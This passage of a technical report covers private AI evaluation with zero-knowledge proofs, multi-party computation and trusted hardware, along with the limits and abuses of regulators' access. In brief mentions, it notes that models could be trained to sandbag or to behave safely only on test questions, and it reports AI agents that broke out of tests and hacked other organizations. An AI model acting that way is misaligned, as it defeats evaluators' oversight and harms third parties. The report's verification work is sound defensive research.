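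Updates are a more ordinary reason for differences. Each new version of the weights needs a new commitment, which takes FlashProve only 39 minutes, but the old score doesn't apply to the new version, so the regulator has to decide which changes require a new test. Behavior can also change while the weights stay the same, because most services add a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions, to every conversation. A model that refuses 990 requests under one system prompt might refuse far fewer under another. The developer should therefore commit to the system prompt it used in the test and prove that its live answers are generated with the same one.

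## Running an evaluation when the test questions are secret too

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights from the evaluator, but the developer still sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them. When the questions must stay secret too, the two sides can run the test in MPC or inside a TEE. MPC is still far too slow for the largest models. A TEE is fast, but it protects the secrets only while its hardware remains secure.

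### Why evaluators hide their questions

A developer that has seen a test can easily train its next model on it, even by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran et al., 2024) cites a review which found that, in 42% of the papers examined, researchers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 by sending the questions through services that could reuse them for training. The leaks came to about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and newer work showing that such leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

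Petrie and colleagues point out that a developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on particular tests of ability, or to behave safely only on the questions in a safety test.

Some test questions are too dangerous to share. A thorough test of knowledge about biological weapons might help someone build a weapon, and the US government's new benchmarks of cyber capability are classified.

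Evaluators can ask a developer to sign a contract and switch off its logs, though they have to trust that no copy of the questions reaches a training run. They can also ask for the weights and run the test themselves, but Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights to protect the test.

If the only worry is that the developer will train on the test questions, there is a simpler solution. The developer commits to its weights before receiving the questions, then proves its score in zero knowledge. Seeing the questions doesn't help the developer because it can no longer change the model. But the evaluator needs new questions for the next model, which is expensive when experts have to write them, and the method doesn't work for questions that the developer must never see.

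### Multiplying secret weights by a secret question

In an MPC evaluation, the developer and the evaluator each run a server. The developer splits every weight into two additive shares, keeps one and sends the other to the evaluator's server. The evaluator does the same with the questions and the answer key. Collusion isn't a concern, because only the developer and the evaluator could pool the shares, and the secrets at risk are their own.

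Suppose a layer's weight matrix W has the rows (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the question, turned into numbers, is x = (3, 1). Modulo 11, the outputs should be 9 and 7. The servers can find them with a Beaver triple for whole matrices: a random matrix A, a random list b and their product c = Ab, all in shares. They open the differences E = W − A and d = x − b, which reveal nothing, and use the formula

Wx = c + Eb + Ad + Ed.

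Let A have the rows (7, 1) and (5, 6), and let b be (4, 9), so that c = Ab is (4, 8) modulo 11. The servers open E, which has the rows (6, 2) and (7, 9), and d, which is (10, 3). The other three terms, Eb, Ad and Ed, are then (9, 10), (7, 2) and (0, 9). The four terms add up to (20, 29), which is (9, 7) modulo 11. One exchange of messages is enough for a matrix of any size, and the servers need to open E only once per test because the weights don't change between questions.

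The servers then apply a non-linear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Modulo 11, the numbers 6 to 10 can stand for −5 to −1, so the output 9 means −2 and should become 0. The servers have to make this change without learning that the number was negative.

SIGMA, a leading MPC system for language models, does this with function secret sharing. A helper called the dealer picks a random mask, say 5, and gives each server one column of a table with 11 rows. The servers add the mask to the hidden 9 and open the sum, 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Since 3 − 5 = −2, the correct result is 0, and row 3 of the table contains it split into the shares 4 and 7. Each server reads its own share and learns nothing about the hidden number. If that number had been 4, the servers would have opened 9, and row 9 would have contained shares of 4.

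For 64-bit numbers, the table would be impossibly long, so function secret sharing compresses each column into a short key. But each mask works only once, because two values with the same mask would reveal the difference between them, so the dealer must prepare new keys for every number at every non-linear step. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the keys for a single query take up 419 GB, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). The dealer also knows all the masks, so it must not collude with either server.

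After the last layer, the servers hold shares of a score for every possible token. For a multiple-choice question, they find the letter with the highest score and compare it with the answer key, which gives them shares of a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. They add these up over all the questions and reveal only the total, or only whether it reaches the pass mark. For written answers, they feed each chosen token back into the model, still in shares, and repeat the calculation for the next one. To grade the answers, they can run a second model in MPC or reveal the text to the evaluator alone.

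Das and colleagues note that MPC usually doesn't hide the model's architecture or the length of the text. The evaluator therefore learns the number of parameters, which is one of the two figures in the formula for training compute. The developer may learn how long each answer is and, since refusals tend to be short, could guess which requests its model refused. The servers can prevent this by generating the same number of tokens for every question, but the test then takes longer.

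### Why non-linear steps dominate the cost

An ordinary chip spends most of its time on matrix multiplication. In MPC, the servers can multiply large matrices in one round of messages, but non-linear steps take many comparisons and often several rounds. Softmax, for example, turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. To compute it, the servers have to find the largest score, compute an exponential for every entry, and divide by the sum. They also have to rescale numbers after multiplying them, which requires more comparisons.

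In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) timed SIGMA running BERT-base, a small language model, on a text of 128 tokens. Softmax, two other non-linear functions and rescaling took 56% of the 1.6 seconds. For the larger GPT-Neo, they took about 47% of the time.

Their own system, FuseFSS, replaces SIGMA's separate protocols for these steps with a standard form that uses one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. On BERT and GPT models, it was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA, sent 9% to 16% less data, and needed keys that were 20% to 24% smaller. The gains were smaller on larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B with 64 tokens of text, the time fell from 12.5 to 10.6 seconds and the keys shrank from 175 to 160 GB. FuseFSS treats the weights as public by default, so a test that hides them would require extra work.

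### What MPC can run today

Das and colleagues surveyed 62 private inference systems, published between 2022 and 2026, that use MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. Of these, 49 protect both the input and the weights. The largest model run with full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when SIGMA set the record. It has not grown since. One newer system runs a 16.4-billion-parameter model, but only about 2.8 billion of the parameters are active for each token. Another reaches 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation.

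Das and colleagues also projected what larger models would cost, by fitting curves to published measurements.

| System | Method | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer, without preparation time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
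| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption, 32 queries at once | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS | The same, one query at a time | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Based on SIGMA's figures, a test with 1,000 one-letter answers would take about 11 hours for a 13-billion-parameter model and four and a half days for a 405-billion-parameter model. Testing the larger model would also use up 4.9 petabytes of keys. If the answers were 100 tokens long and every token took as much time as the first, testing the larger model would take more than a year.

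These projections are rough. When Das and colleagues fitted the SIGMA curve without the 13-billion-parameter model, it predicted that model's time to within 7.7%, but a 405-billion-parameter model is 31 times as large as any they had data for. They estimate the gap with ordinary inference at three to five orders of magnitude for a 70-billion-parameter model, so improvements like those of FuseFSS won't close it soon. Faster chips would help only partly, because the systems would still have to exchange 18 to 58 GB per token for a model that size, which takes 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection. Moving SIGMA's 1.4 terabytes of keys would take about 20 minutes even on a fast local network.

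Most of the numbers also come from systems that are secure only if every party follows the protocol. Of the 62 systems, 55 are secure only against these "semi-honest" parties, four are secure against malicious ones, and the other three are unclear. A regulator would need security against malicious parties, which takes more computation and communication.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, by Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), shows how much easier the problem is when only the questions are secret. Their protocol uses two servers, which may be malicious but must not collude. It is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA and can run Llama 2 70B. An evaluator without enough chips could use it to test an open model on the servers of two competing cloud companies, but could not use it to test a closed model.

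### Making sure it is the committed model

Even malicious security guarantees only that the servers ran the agreed calculation on whatever the parties entered. A developer could therefore commit to the model it sells and enter a more cautious model for the test. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, which ties the secret inputs of an MPC to earlier commitments.

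The servers can check the weights by recomputing the commitment inside the MPC and comparing it with the published one. If the commitment is a hash, this is very slow because hashing consists mostly of non-linear steps. If each weight has its own Pedersen commitment, the servers can combine all the weights into one random sum and check only that sum, but somebody has to compute and store a commitment for every weight.

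Arc uses a single polynomial commitment to all the weights. The weights 2, 3, 1 and 4 from the matrix above become the coefficients of

2t + 3t² + t³ + 4t⁴.

The developer also commits to a random mask, say 5, and enters it in the MPC along with its weights. The servers then pick a random t, say 3, and use their shares of the weights to compute the polynomial's value at t. Modulo 11, the powers of 3 are 3, 9, 5 and 4, so the value is 6 + 27 + 5 + 16 = 54, which is 10 modulo 11. Because the powers are public, each server can do this on its own shares without sending any messages. The servers add the mask so that the value reveals nothing about the weights, then open the result, 10 + 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.

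Finally, the developer proves that the committed polynomial and the committed mask also add up to 4 at t = 3. If the developer had changed the last weight from 4 to 5, the servers would have opened 8, and the proof would have failed. With the much larger modulus used in practice, a different model has almost no chance of passing.

Lycklama and colleagues designed Arc for audits that may happen long after a model answered a question. The customer gets a receipt with commitments to the training data, the model, the question and the answer. In a later audit, everyone has to enter the same data again, and if a check fails, the protocol identifies who is at fault. If an evaluator committed to its questions, the same check would keep it from replacing them with harder ones after seeing a draft result.

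The largest model they tested was a version of BERT with 85 million parameters.

| | Arc | SHA-3 hash | Pedersen commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time added to 5.4 days of training in MPC | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |
| Size of the receipt for one answer | 720 bytes | 608 bytes | 11 GB |

In tests, Arc's check was up to 10,000 times as fast as the alternatives. It still takes at least ten times as long as answering a single question in MPC, but an evaluator has to check the weights only once per test. Nobody has tried it on a model anywhere near the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost 5,000 times as large as this version of BERT. The polynomial commitment used in Arc's tests also needs a trusted setup, so it has a trapdoor. A Pedersen vector commitment would avoid this, but checking it takes longer the more weights there are.

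### Five settings for a private benchmark

TRUCE, an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India, lets the model's owner and the test's owner choose whom to trust. Either side can request an evaluation, but both must agree to it. TRUCE then issues a temporary certificate that lets the two sides identify each other and encrypt their connection. After the evaluation, it publishes the score on a leaderboard.

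| Setting | Where the test runs | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model owner | The developer's own service | The developer | Only the developer |
| Trusted dataset owner | The evaluator's machines, with an open model | Only the evaluator | Everyone |
| Trusted third party | The third party's machines | The evaluator and the third party | The developer and the third party |
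| TEE | A sealed part of a chip | Only the evaluator, if the hardware is secure | Only the developer, if the hardware is secure |
| MPC | One server on each side | Only the evaluator, if both sides follow the protocol | Only the developer, if both sides follow the protocol |

Rajore and colleagues compared a trusted third party, a TEE and MPC on the same type of chip, an H100. Llama 2 7B took 0.0530 seconds per question on the third party's machine, 0.0535 in a TEE and 12.3 in MPC, for which TRUCE uses SIGMA. At these speeds, the full test of 5,153 questions would take less than five minutes in a TEE and about 17.5 hours in MPC. The two MPC servers would also exchange 199,000 GB of data, compared with the 26 GB needed to load the model and the test into a TEE. The servers had a 24-gigabit connection between them, and the test would take far longer on an ordinary one.

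### Two pilots in sealed hardware

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried a TEE evaluation with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Each side set up a server with its real material and a mock version in the same format. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions and submitted it with rules about who could see what. Both sides then read and approved the code.

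They also checked the TEE's attestation, a signed report with a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up. The real model and questions were then sent through encrypted channels to an H100 on Microsoft's cloud. The TEE ran the test, sent the results to the researcher who had started it, and shut down.

GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the secret test questions. Neither side needed direct access to the other's weights or questions, but both saw all the code, including the model's full architecture. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Most of that time was spent reaching agreement, and the transfer and computation took only 71 seconds.

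The follow-up in *Double Blind Evals* used real secrets. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) provided unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them itself. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own secret questions about harmful content.

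Google also wanted to hide some of its code, which is a problem when both sides are supposed to approve everything that runs. Trask and colleagues suggest letting a party hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. But Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

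The test's main weakness as evidence is that Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore depended on the company it was hiding the questions from. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its hash. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to address them. A regulator should insist on a different cloud company and an independent attestation service.

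### What a TEE asks people to trust

A TEE's guarantees depend on secret numbers the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to sign attestations, and the manufacturer publishes certificates to show that the signatures come from a genuine chip. If the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, someone could fake a TEE and read everything people send to it. The lowest layers of software are also closed source, so users have to trust AMD or Intel. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantees.

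Attackers may also be able to break in without the chip maker's help, since researchers have found several kinds of weakness in earlier TEEs. Side channels reveal secrets through timing, power use or traces left in shared parts of the processor. Fault attacks disturb the chip so that it makes errors the attacker can exploit. Memory aliasing makes the processor treat two addresses as the same piece of memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these problems with new firmware, and an attestation shows which version a chip runs, so users can refuse chips with outdated firmware.

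Physical access is harder to defend against. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that TEEs usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and recommends enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering. Housing the chip with the developer puts the questions at greater risk, while housing it with the evaluator does the same to the weights. Losing the weights would be worse, because an evaluator can write new questions but a developer can't make stolen weights secret again. The best compromise seems to be to keep the chip in a guarded building run by a third party. In MPC, by contrast, physical access to one's own server reveals only random-looking shares.

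*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on TEEs from different manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false score less likely, but each additional TEE is another place where the weights or questions could leak.

Their system also binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the signed result in a log. Customers can later request evidence from a TEE that the model it is running is the one that received that score. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's processors, without a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. A GPU with a built-in TEE, such as the H100, avoids most of this cost because the TEE adds less than 5% overhead.

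According to the workshop report, current TEEs are impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. Such models need many chips, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between chips could reveal information about the model.

### Choosing between the three methods

A TEE is currently the only practical way to run a secret test on a large closed model. To check the TEE's results, an evaluator could later release a small random sample of the questions and have the developer prove in zero knowledge how the same model answers them. A mismatch would expose a false result, but this check can't show whether the TEE leaked anything. MPC is more suitable for small models, or for short tests between parties that don't trust any chip maker.

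| | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the evaluator | Weights, but usually not the architecture | Weights, but usually not the architecture | Weights, and code if the evaluator accepts this |
| Hidden from the developer | Questions and answer key | Nothing that the model reads | Questions and answer key |
| Largest model shown | 13 billion parameters, with SIGMA | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token, with Anthropic's FlashProve | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one H100 |
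| Cost | 12 to 38 seconds per token with SIGMA, for 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of processing a prompt | Less than 5% more computing time, plus the time to review code |
| Link to the committed model | A separate check, such as Arc's | Part of the proof | A signed hash of the weights |
| Trust required | In most systems, that both sides follow the protocol; in SIGMA, also that the dealer doesn't collude | The proof system and the software that checks it | The chip makers, the cloud company, the attestation service and the software in the TEE |

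## What changes when the auditor is a government

In most of the examples so far, the regulator only receives a result and checks it. A public body could also run one of the servers, generate the parameters g and h, choose what the servers compute, and punish anyone who refuses to take part. Each role lets it undermine a different guarantee.

| Role | What the public body could break | What would limit the damage |
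|---|---|---|
| Receiving the output | Secrecy of the inputs, by combining the output with figures it already has | Large groups and few queries |
| Running a server | Secrecy, with the help of enough other operators; delivery of the result, by aborting | Operators that it can't command |
| Generating public parameters | Binding of Pedersen commitments; soundness of proofs that need a trusted setup | Parameters derived from a public seed or generated jointly |
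| Writing the rules | Secrecy, by choosing a function that reveals too much; equal treatment of companies | Public rules that the operators approve in advance |
| Punishing | The assumption that operators don't collude, by threatening those who refuse | Independent courts, and evidence that outsiders can check |

Two agencies of the same state may also count as one party. A protocol that relies on their independence provides less security than it appears to if one minister can instruct both.

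### What a regulator can learn from correct answers

MPC guarantees less secrecy than people often assume. Under the standard definition, given in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018), parties who pool their knowledge learn nothing about the others' inputs except what they can infer from their own inputs and the output, which is sometimes enough to reveal the others' inputs completely.

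Anyone who knows the total for n developers and the figures of n − 1 of them can find the remaining figure by subtraction. For companies to do this, n − 1 competitors would have to collude. A regulator may not need anyone to collude, because it can collect figures in ordinary investigations.

A minimum group size, like the five employers in the Boston wage study, only partly solves the problem. Suppose five developers used 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 units. The developer with 10 can subtract its own figure from the total of 100 to learn that the largest used at most 90, which is only 12.5% too high. The United Nations brief notes that only a small number of companies can develop frontier AI, so lopsided totals are likely. Anyone can also work out a developer's figure from the totals for two groups that differ only by that developer. If the servers publish a total of 9 for Alder, Birch and Cedar and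 then 5 for Alder and Birch, Cedar's figure must be 4. The minimum size therefore also has to apply to the difference between any two groups.

Yes-or-no answers reveal less than the exact figure, but a regulator that is allowed to vary the threshold can still run a binary search. Even if the law allows only three questions about a figure between 0 and 10^25, the regulator can narrow it to a range of 1.25 × 10^24.

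Even if the law fixes the threshold, the regulator can still carry out the search with an accomplice's help. Suppose the servers may only report whether the total has reached 12, and Alder secretly works with the regulator. If the answer is no when Alder enters 4 and yes when it enters 5, Birch and Cedar must have 7 units between them. This attack fails if every input must match a commitment published beforehand, because repeating the computation then always gives the same answer.

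A regulator that chooses the function can learn every developer's figure from a single query. It could ask for a weighted sum and present the weights as adjustments for different types of chip. If three developers' figures were 2, 3 and 4, then with weights of 1, 100 and 10,000 and a large modulus, the servers would report 2 + 300 + 40,000 = 40,302, and the regulator could read all three figures from the digits. The server operators should therefore inspect every function, including its weights, before they run it.

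Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to published results, so that changing one developer's input can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter. In a common method, the average size of the noise is the largest possible input divided by ε. If the largest input is 10^26 and ε is 1, that average is 10^26. For six developers whose inputs total 2 × 10^26, the published total would typically be off by half. For 10,000 firms that use a tenth of the maximum on average, the same noise would be only 0.1% of the total.

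Adding noise to answers also requires limiting the number of queries, because averaging 100 noisy answers to the same question reduces the error tenfold. The servers have to generate the noise jointly, since a regulator that generated it could subtract it. For AI compute, strict limits on who may ask what seem more useful than noise because there are so few developers.

### Servers within reach of a court

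In the Shamir scheme from earlier, any two of the three servers can recover a number. Alder's shares were 5, 8 and 0. If the regulator runs server 1, it already holds the 5, and getting the 8 from server 2 would let it compute Alder's figure, 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. The scheme tolerates only one colluding server, and the regulator already counts as that one, so the figure stays private only if neither of the other servers gives the regulator its share.

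The rival interests, reputations and legal risks that discouraged collusion in Denmark and Boston offer much less protection against a state. A court or security agency can order an operator to hand over its shares, and a contract that forbids this is unlikely to be a defense.

Such orders are routine for other kinds of data. Frankle and colleagues cite Google's figures for 2016, when American law enforcement agencies sent the company 27,850 requests for data on 57,392 accounts. Courts often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the person under investigation. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired the paper, observes that courts forget about many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. Companies rarely appeal, because cooperating is cheaper. If a court treated shares like other business records, a developer might never find out that two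 server operators had received orders in the same week.

Operators can protect past inputs by deleting their shares as soon as a computation ends, but this doesn't help against a government order that arrives before the computation. A developer can protect itself better by running one of the servers in a protocol like SPDZ, which keeps inputs secret unless all the servers collude. The government then can't reconstruct the developer's figure without the developer's share. It may still order the developer to hand over the figure, but it can't do so without the developer knowing. The drawback is that the developer can abort the computation.

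Another option is to spread the servers across several countries. Suppose five operators use a threshold of three, with two servers in the United States and one each in Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore. American courts can obtain two shares, so they need one more from abroad. If each of the other three countries independently has a 10% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 27%. With a threshold of four, two of them would have to help, and the chance falls to about 3%, but the audit could survive the loss of only one server instead of two. Allies are also likely to make such decisions together, so the real risk could be considerably higher.

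Planners have to consider each server's owners, staff and suppliers as well as its location, because a government may be able to reach servers outside its territory. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers have to produce data they control even if they store it abroad, so a US cloud company's server in Zurich should count as American. If all five operators install updates from the same software company, that company's government could try to obtain the shares through an update.

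Frankle and colleagues propose computing their court statistics on twelve servers, one for each of twelve federal courts of appeals. The figures stay secret as long as one server remains honest and secure. This is strong protection against a clerk who wants to see the figures, but a foreign AI developer would have to treat all twelve servers as a single party because the courts are all part of the US government.

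Sealed hardware faces the same difficulty. The United Nations brief expresses doubt that confidential computing, which relies on TEEs, would be secure against every state. It suggests neutral data centers that the parties build and guard together, and multilateral inspections of hardware and software for backdoors. A jointly guarded building would also protect MPC servers from physical seizure, but the operators' employees could still receive orders from their home governments.

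### Forged openings and favored companies

A government that supplies the Pedersen generator h may know its discrete logarithm, the trapdoor. To forge an opening of a developer's commitment, it also needs a valid opening of that commitment, because it can't otherwise compute the commitment's discrete logarithm. A regulator can easily get valid openings, since developers may open commitments to it in confidence.

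Suppose Birch has shown the regulator that its commitment in the toy group opens to 3 units with the random value 4. With the trapdoor, the regulator can also open the same commitment to 9 units with the random value 6, and the state could then tell a court that Birch had committed to 9 units.

Birch can show the court its own opening. Two different openings prove that somebody knew the trapdoor, but they don't identify who, so the state could accuse Birch of the forgery. The state could also use the trapdoor to help a national company replace an embarrassing figure with a lower one. Deriving h from a public seed prevents both. For proof systems that can't avoid a secret setup, Frankle and colleagues recommend that reputable institutions from different branches of government generate the keys together in MPC. The keys are then sound if at least one participant behaves correctly. An international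 scheme would need participants from several countries for the same reason.

A state can favor a company without breaking any cryptography. It can pass the three developers' total to Cedar, which subtracts its own 4 units and learns that its rivals used 5 between them. It can choose counting rules that suit Cedar, such as an assumed chip utilization of 50%, which overstates compute for companies whose actual utilization is lower. It can also audit Cedar's rivals more often. Published rules and a jointly generated random number for selecting audits would make such favoritism harder to hide.

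Some rules can't be public, such as the US government's classified benchmarks of cyber capability. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that a government follows rules whose content stays secret. An agency could commit to a benchmark and a pass mark before testing any company, then prove that it applied the same ones to all of them. The proof wouldn't show that the benchmark was fair.

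### The case for simply demanding the data

These precautions may seem pointless when a government can demand the data, as it now can in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, and it can fine the provider for incorrect or misleading answers. *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate the model itself if this information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have.

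Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only deal with providers informally until 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

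For a single developer within the EU's reach, the objection is strong. Inspectors with full access can check things that no cryptographic proof covers, such as whether a training job is labeled correctly. A regulator would be unwise to trade that access for a range proof. The best arguments for cryptography concern what happens to the data after inspectors have seen it, and cases where the developer or government is outside the EU's reach.

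Every file the Commission collects is a copy that someone could steal or leak. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but that duty can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Someone who stole a commitment with a range proof would learn little more than the range that the committed number falls in.

Documents can also reach people who work closely with rivals. When the European Commission notifies a company of preliminary findings against it, the company may ask to see the file. Normally, its outside lawyers and technical experts can then read the unredacted documents, including material from competitors. The Commission forbids these advisers to share what they read, and they must report taking a job with the company or another firm in the same market within three years of the investigation's end. But they will still know what they read, as will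 officials who move to industry.

Limits on how a regulator may use data are similarly hard to enforce once it has the data. The Commission must state why it wants information, but a full compute log would also reveal information about a developer's costs, suppliers and next model. If the developer supplies only a proof, the regulator has no log to reuse for another purpose.

Legal powers are also much weaker abroad. A developer with no business in the EU has little reason to fear an EU fine, and a government that considers its companies' weights strategic assets may forbid them to hand the weights over. A small country may have no way to compel a foreign developer. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that small actors could use these technologies to audit information they can't access themselves. A developer could send the same proof to 50 governments without creating 50 copies of its logs.

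These arguments support requiring proofs from every developer, and data only from those whose proofs fail or conflict with other evidence. This could fit the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has received is insufficient. The AI Office would first have to decide when a proof counts as sufficient.

### How Estonia's tax authority chose

Estonia's tax authority faced a similar choice in 2013. It estimated that VAT fraud cost the country more than €220 million a year, partly because companies left sales out of their declarations. The government proposed that companies list their invoices for every partner with whom they traded more than €1,000 a month, so that software could match each sale with the corresponding purchase. A traders' association worried that a tax officer could copy the database and use it in a later business career.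 The president vetoed the law, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

*How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* (Bogdanov, Jõemets et al.) describes an alternative offered by Cybernetica, a technology company. Companies would split their invoices into shares for three hosts: the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association, and a registry agency under the Ministry of Justice. The hosts would compute a risk score for each company. The tax board would see only the scores, and could then request detailed records from suspicious companies.

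Two of the three proposed hosts were state bodies. Three-server protocols of this kind usually tolerate only one corrupt server, so the state could probably have read every invoice without the traders' help by combining what its two servers held. The prototype also used a semi-honest protocol. Bogdanov and colleagues relied on the other hosts to notice and block any suspicious series of queries. The tax board could check inputs by comparing totals computed with MPC with the public part of each company's declaration, much as an AI regulator could compare committed compute with cloud bills.

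The board's representatives accepted that MPC gave better protection than existing technology, but its risk analysts were used to keeping their algorithms to themselves and worried that they would now have to agree on them with the other hosts. Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated that the prototype would take ten days to process one month of data, with 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, on hardware costing €20,000. The board was used to processing VAT returns in three days. The researchers thought they could make the prototype about ten times as fast.

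The president eventually let a revised law pass, which gave companies more time to prepare, and the tax board built an unencrypted system. For an audit of a few dozen compute figures, the analysts' objection is a bigger problem than speed. An agency with classified tests or secret criteria for choosing whom to inspect would be just as reluctant to show them to other server operators.

Estonia later used MPC on real government records. Bogdanov (2015) describes a system for linking tax and education records to find out whether students who worked during their studies were failing to graduate on time because of it. Two state bodies and Cybernetica ran the servers. This was a one-off statistical study, and the state already held both sets of records, so nobody had to persuade companies to trust it with new data.

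### Auditing the auditor

The same tools can also hold a government accountable for its secret demands, which is the purpose of the design by Frankle and colleagues. A judge who signs a secret surveillance order publishes a commitment to it on an append-only ledger, along with the date the seal expires. The agency using the order commits to its request for data and proves in zero knowledge that the request matches the order. The company commits to the data it hands over, with a similar proof. The public can check that each step follows from the previous one and can ask for the order once the seal expires. Pedersen commitments suit this task because they are perfectly hiding.

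The judges also use MPC to publish statistics, such as how many orders they issued for data from Google. Each judge splits their figure into shares for the twelve courts of appeals. In tests, adding up 1,000 judges' figures took less than 20 seconds. Counting how many judges exceeded a given number was much slower, but fast enough for an occasional report. Frankle and colleagues warn against publishing too often, because someone could match small changes in the statistics with the timing of particular investigations. According to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*, the system was a proof of concept in 2018, and the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

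An AI audit could record every official demand for shares, logs or weights in a similar ledger. Server operators could agree to comply only with orders that have a matching commitment, as far as the law allows. Developers would see how many orders there were but couldn't read them.

EU inspections could also use such a record. The European Commission may require a developer to stop logging the Commission's access to a model. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but also leaves it with no evidence of what the inspectors copied. The Commission could keep its own log, publish a commitment to it each day, and open the log to a court if the developer complained.

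A ledger has little effect if everyone involved wants to hide the same thing. If an agency and a company both post nothing, or post matching false entries, Frankle and colleagues see no technical way to detect it. They rely on judges to ask for the missing documentation when the data appears as evidence in court. A state that secretly exempts its national AI company from a compute limit could hide the exemption in the same way, and the case might never reach a court.

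### Refusals, aborts and fines

A regulator that can fine developers can treat a refusal to take part as an offense, but an aborted computation is harder to judge. The cause could be a network failure, a developer that disliked the result, or the regulator's own server, and in ordinary SPDZ the other parties can't tell which. If the law fined the developer after every abort, a hostile state could cause an abort itself and then fine the developer for it.

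A fairer rule would require a rerun with the same committed inputs, using a protocol with identifiable abort. A developer that stopped the second run would face a fine, but if the regulator's server stopped it, the developer should count as having complied. The European Commission's procedure gives a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, so it would have time to present its records of the protocol.

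Covert security catches cheating only with a known probability, but it enforces honesty with less overhead. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the protocol also produces proof of cheating that outsiders can check, that proof could support legal action. *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues) gives a general method for building such protocols for many parties.

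Agrawal and colleagues use this idea to check that a developer enters the model it committed to. The developer's commitment is a list of fingerprints of the model, one for each possible challenge. During the MPC, the verifier secretly picks a challenge, and the protocol computes the fingerprint for that challenge from the model the developer entered. A different model gives the wrong fingerprint for about half the challenges, so p is about 50%. This check was up to 60 times as fast as one using the SHA-3 hash function.

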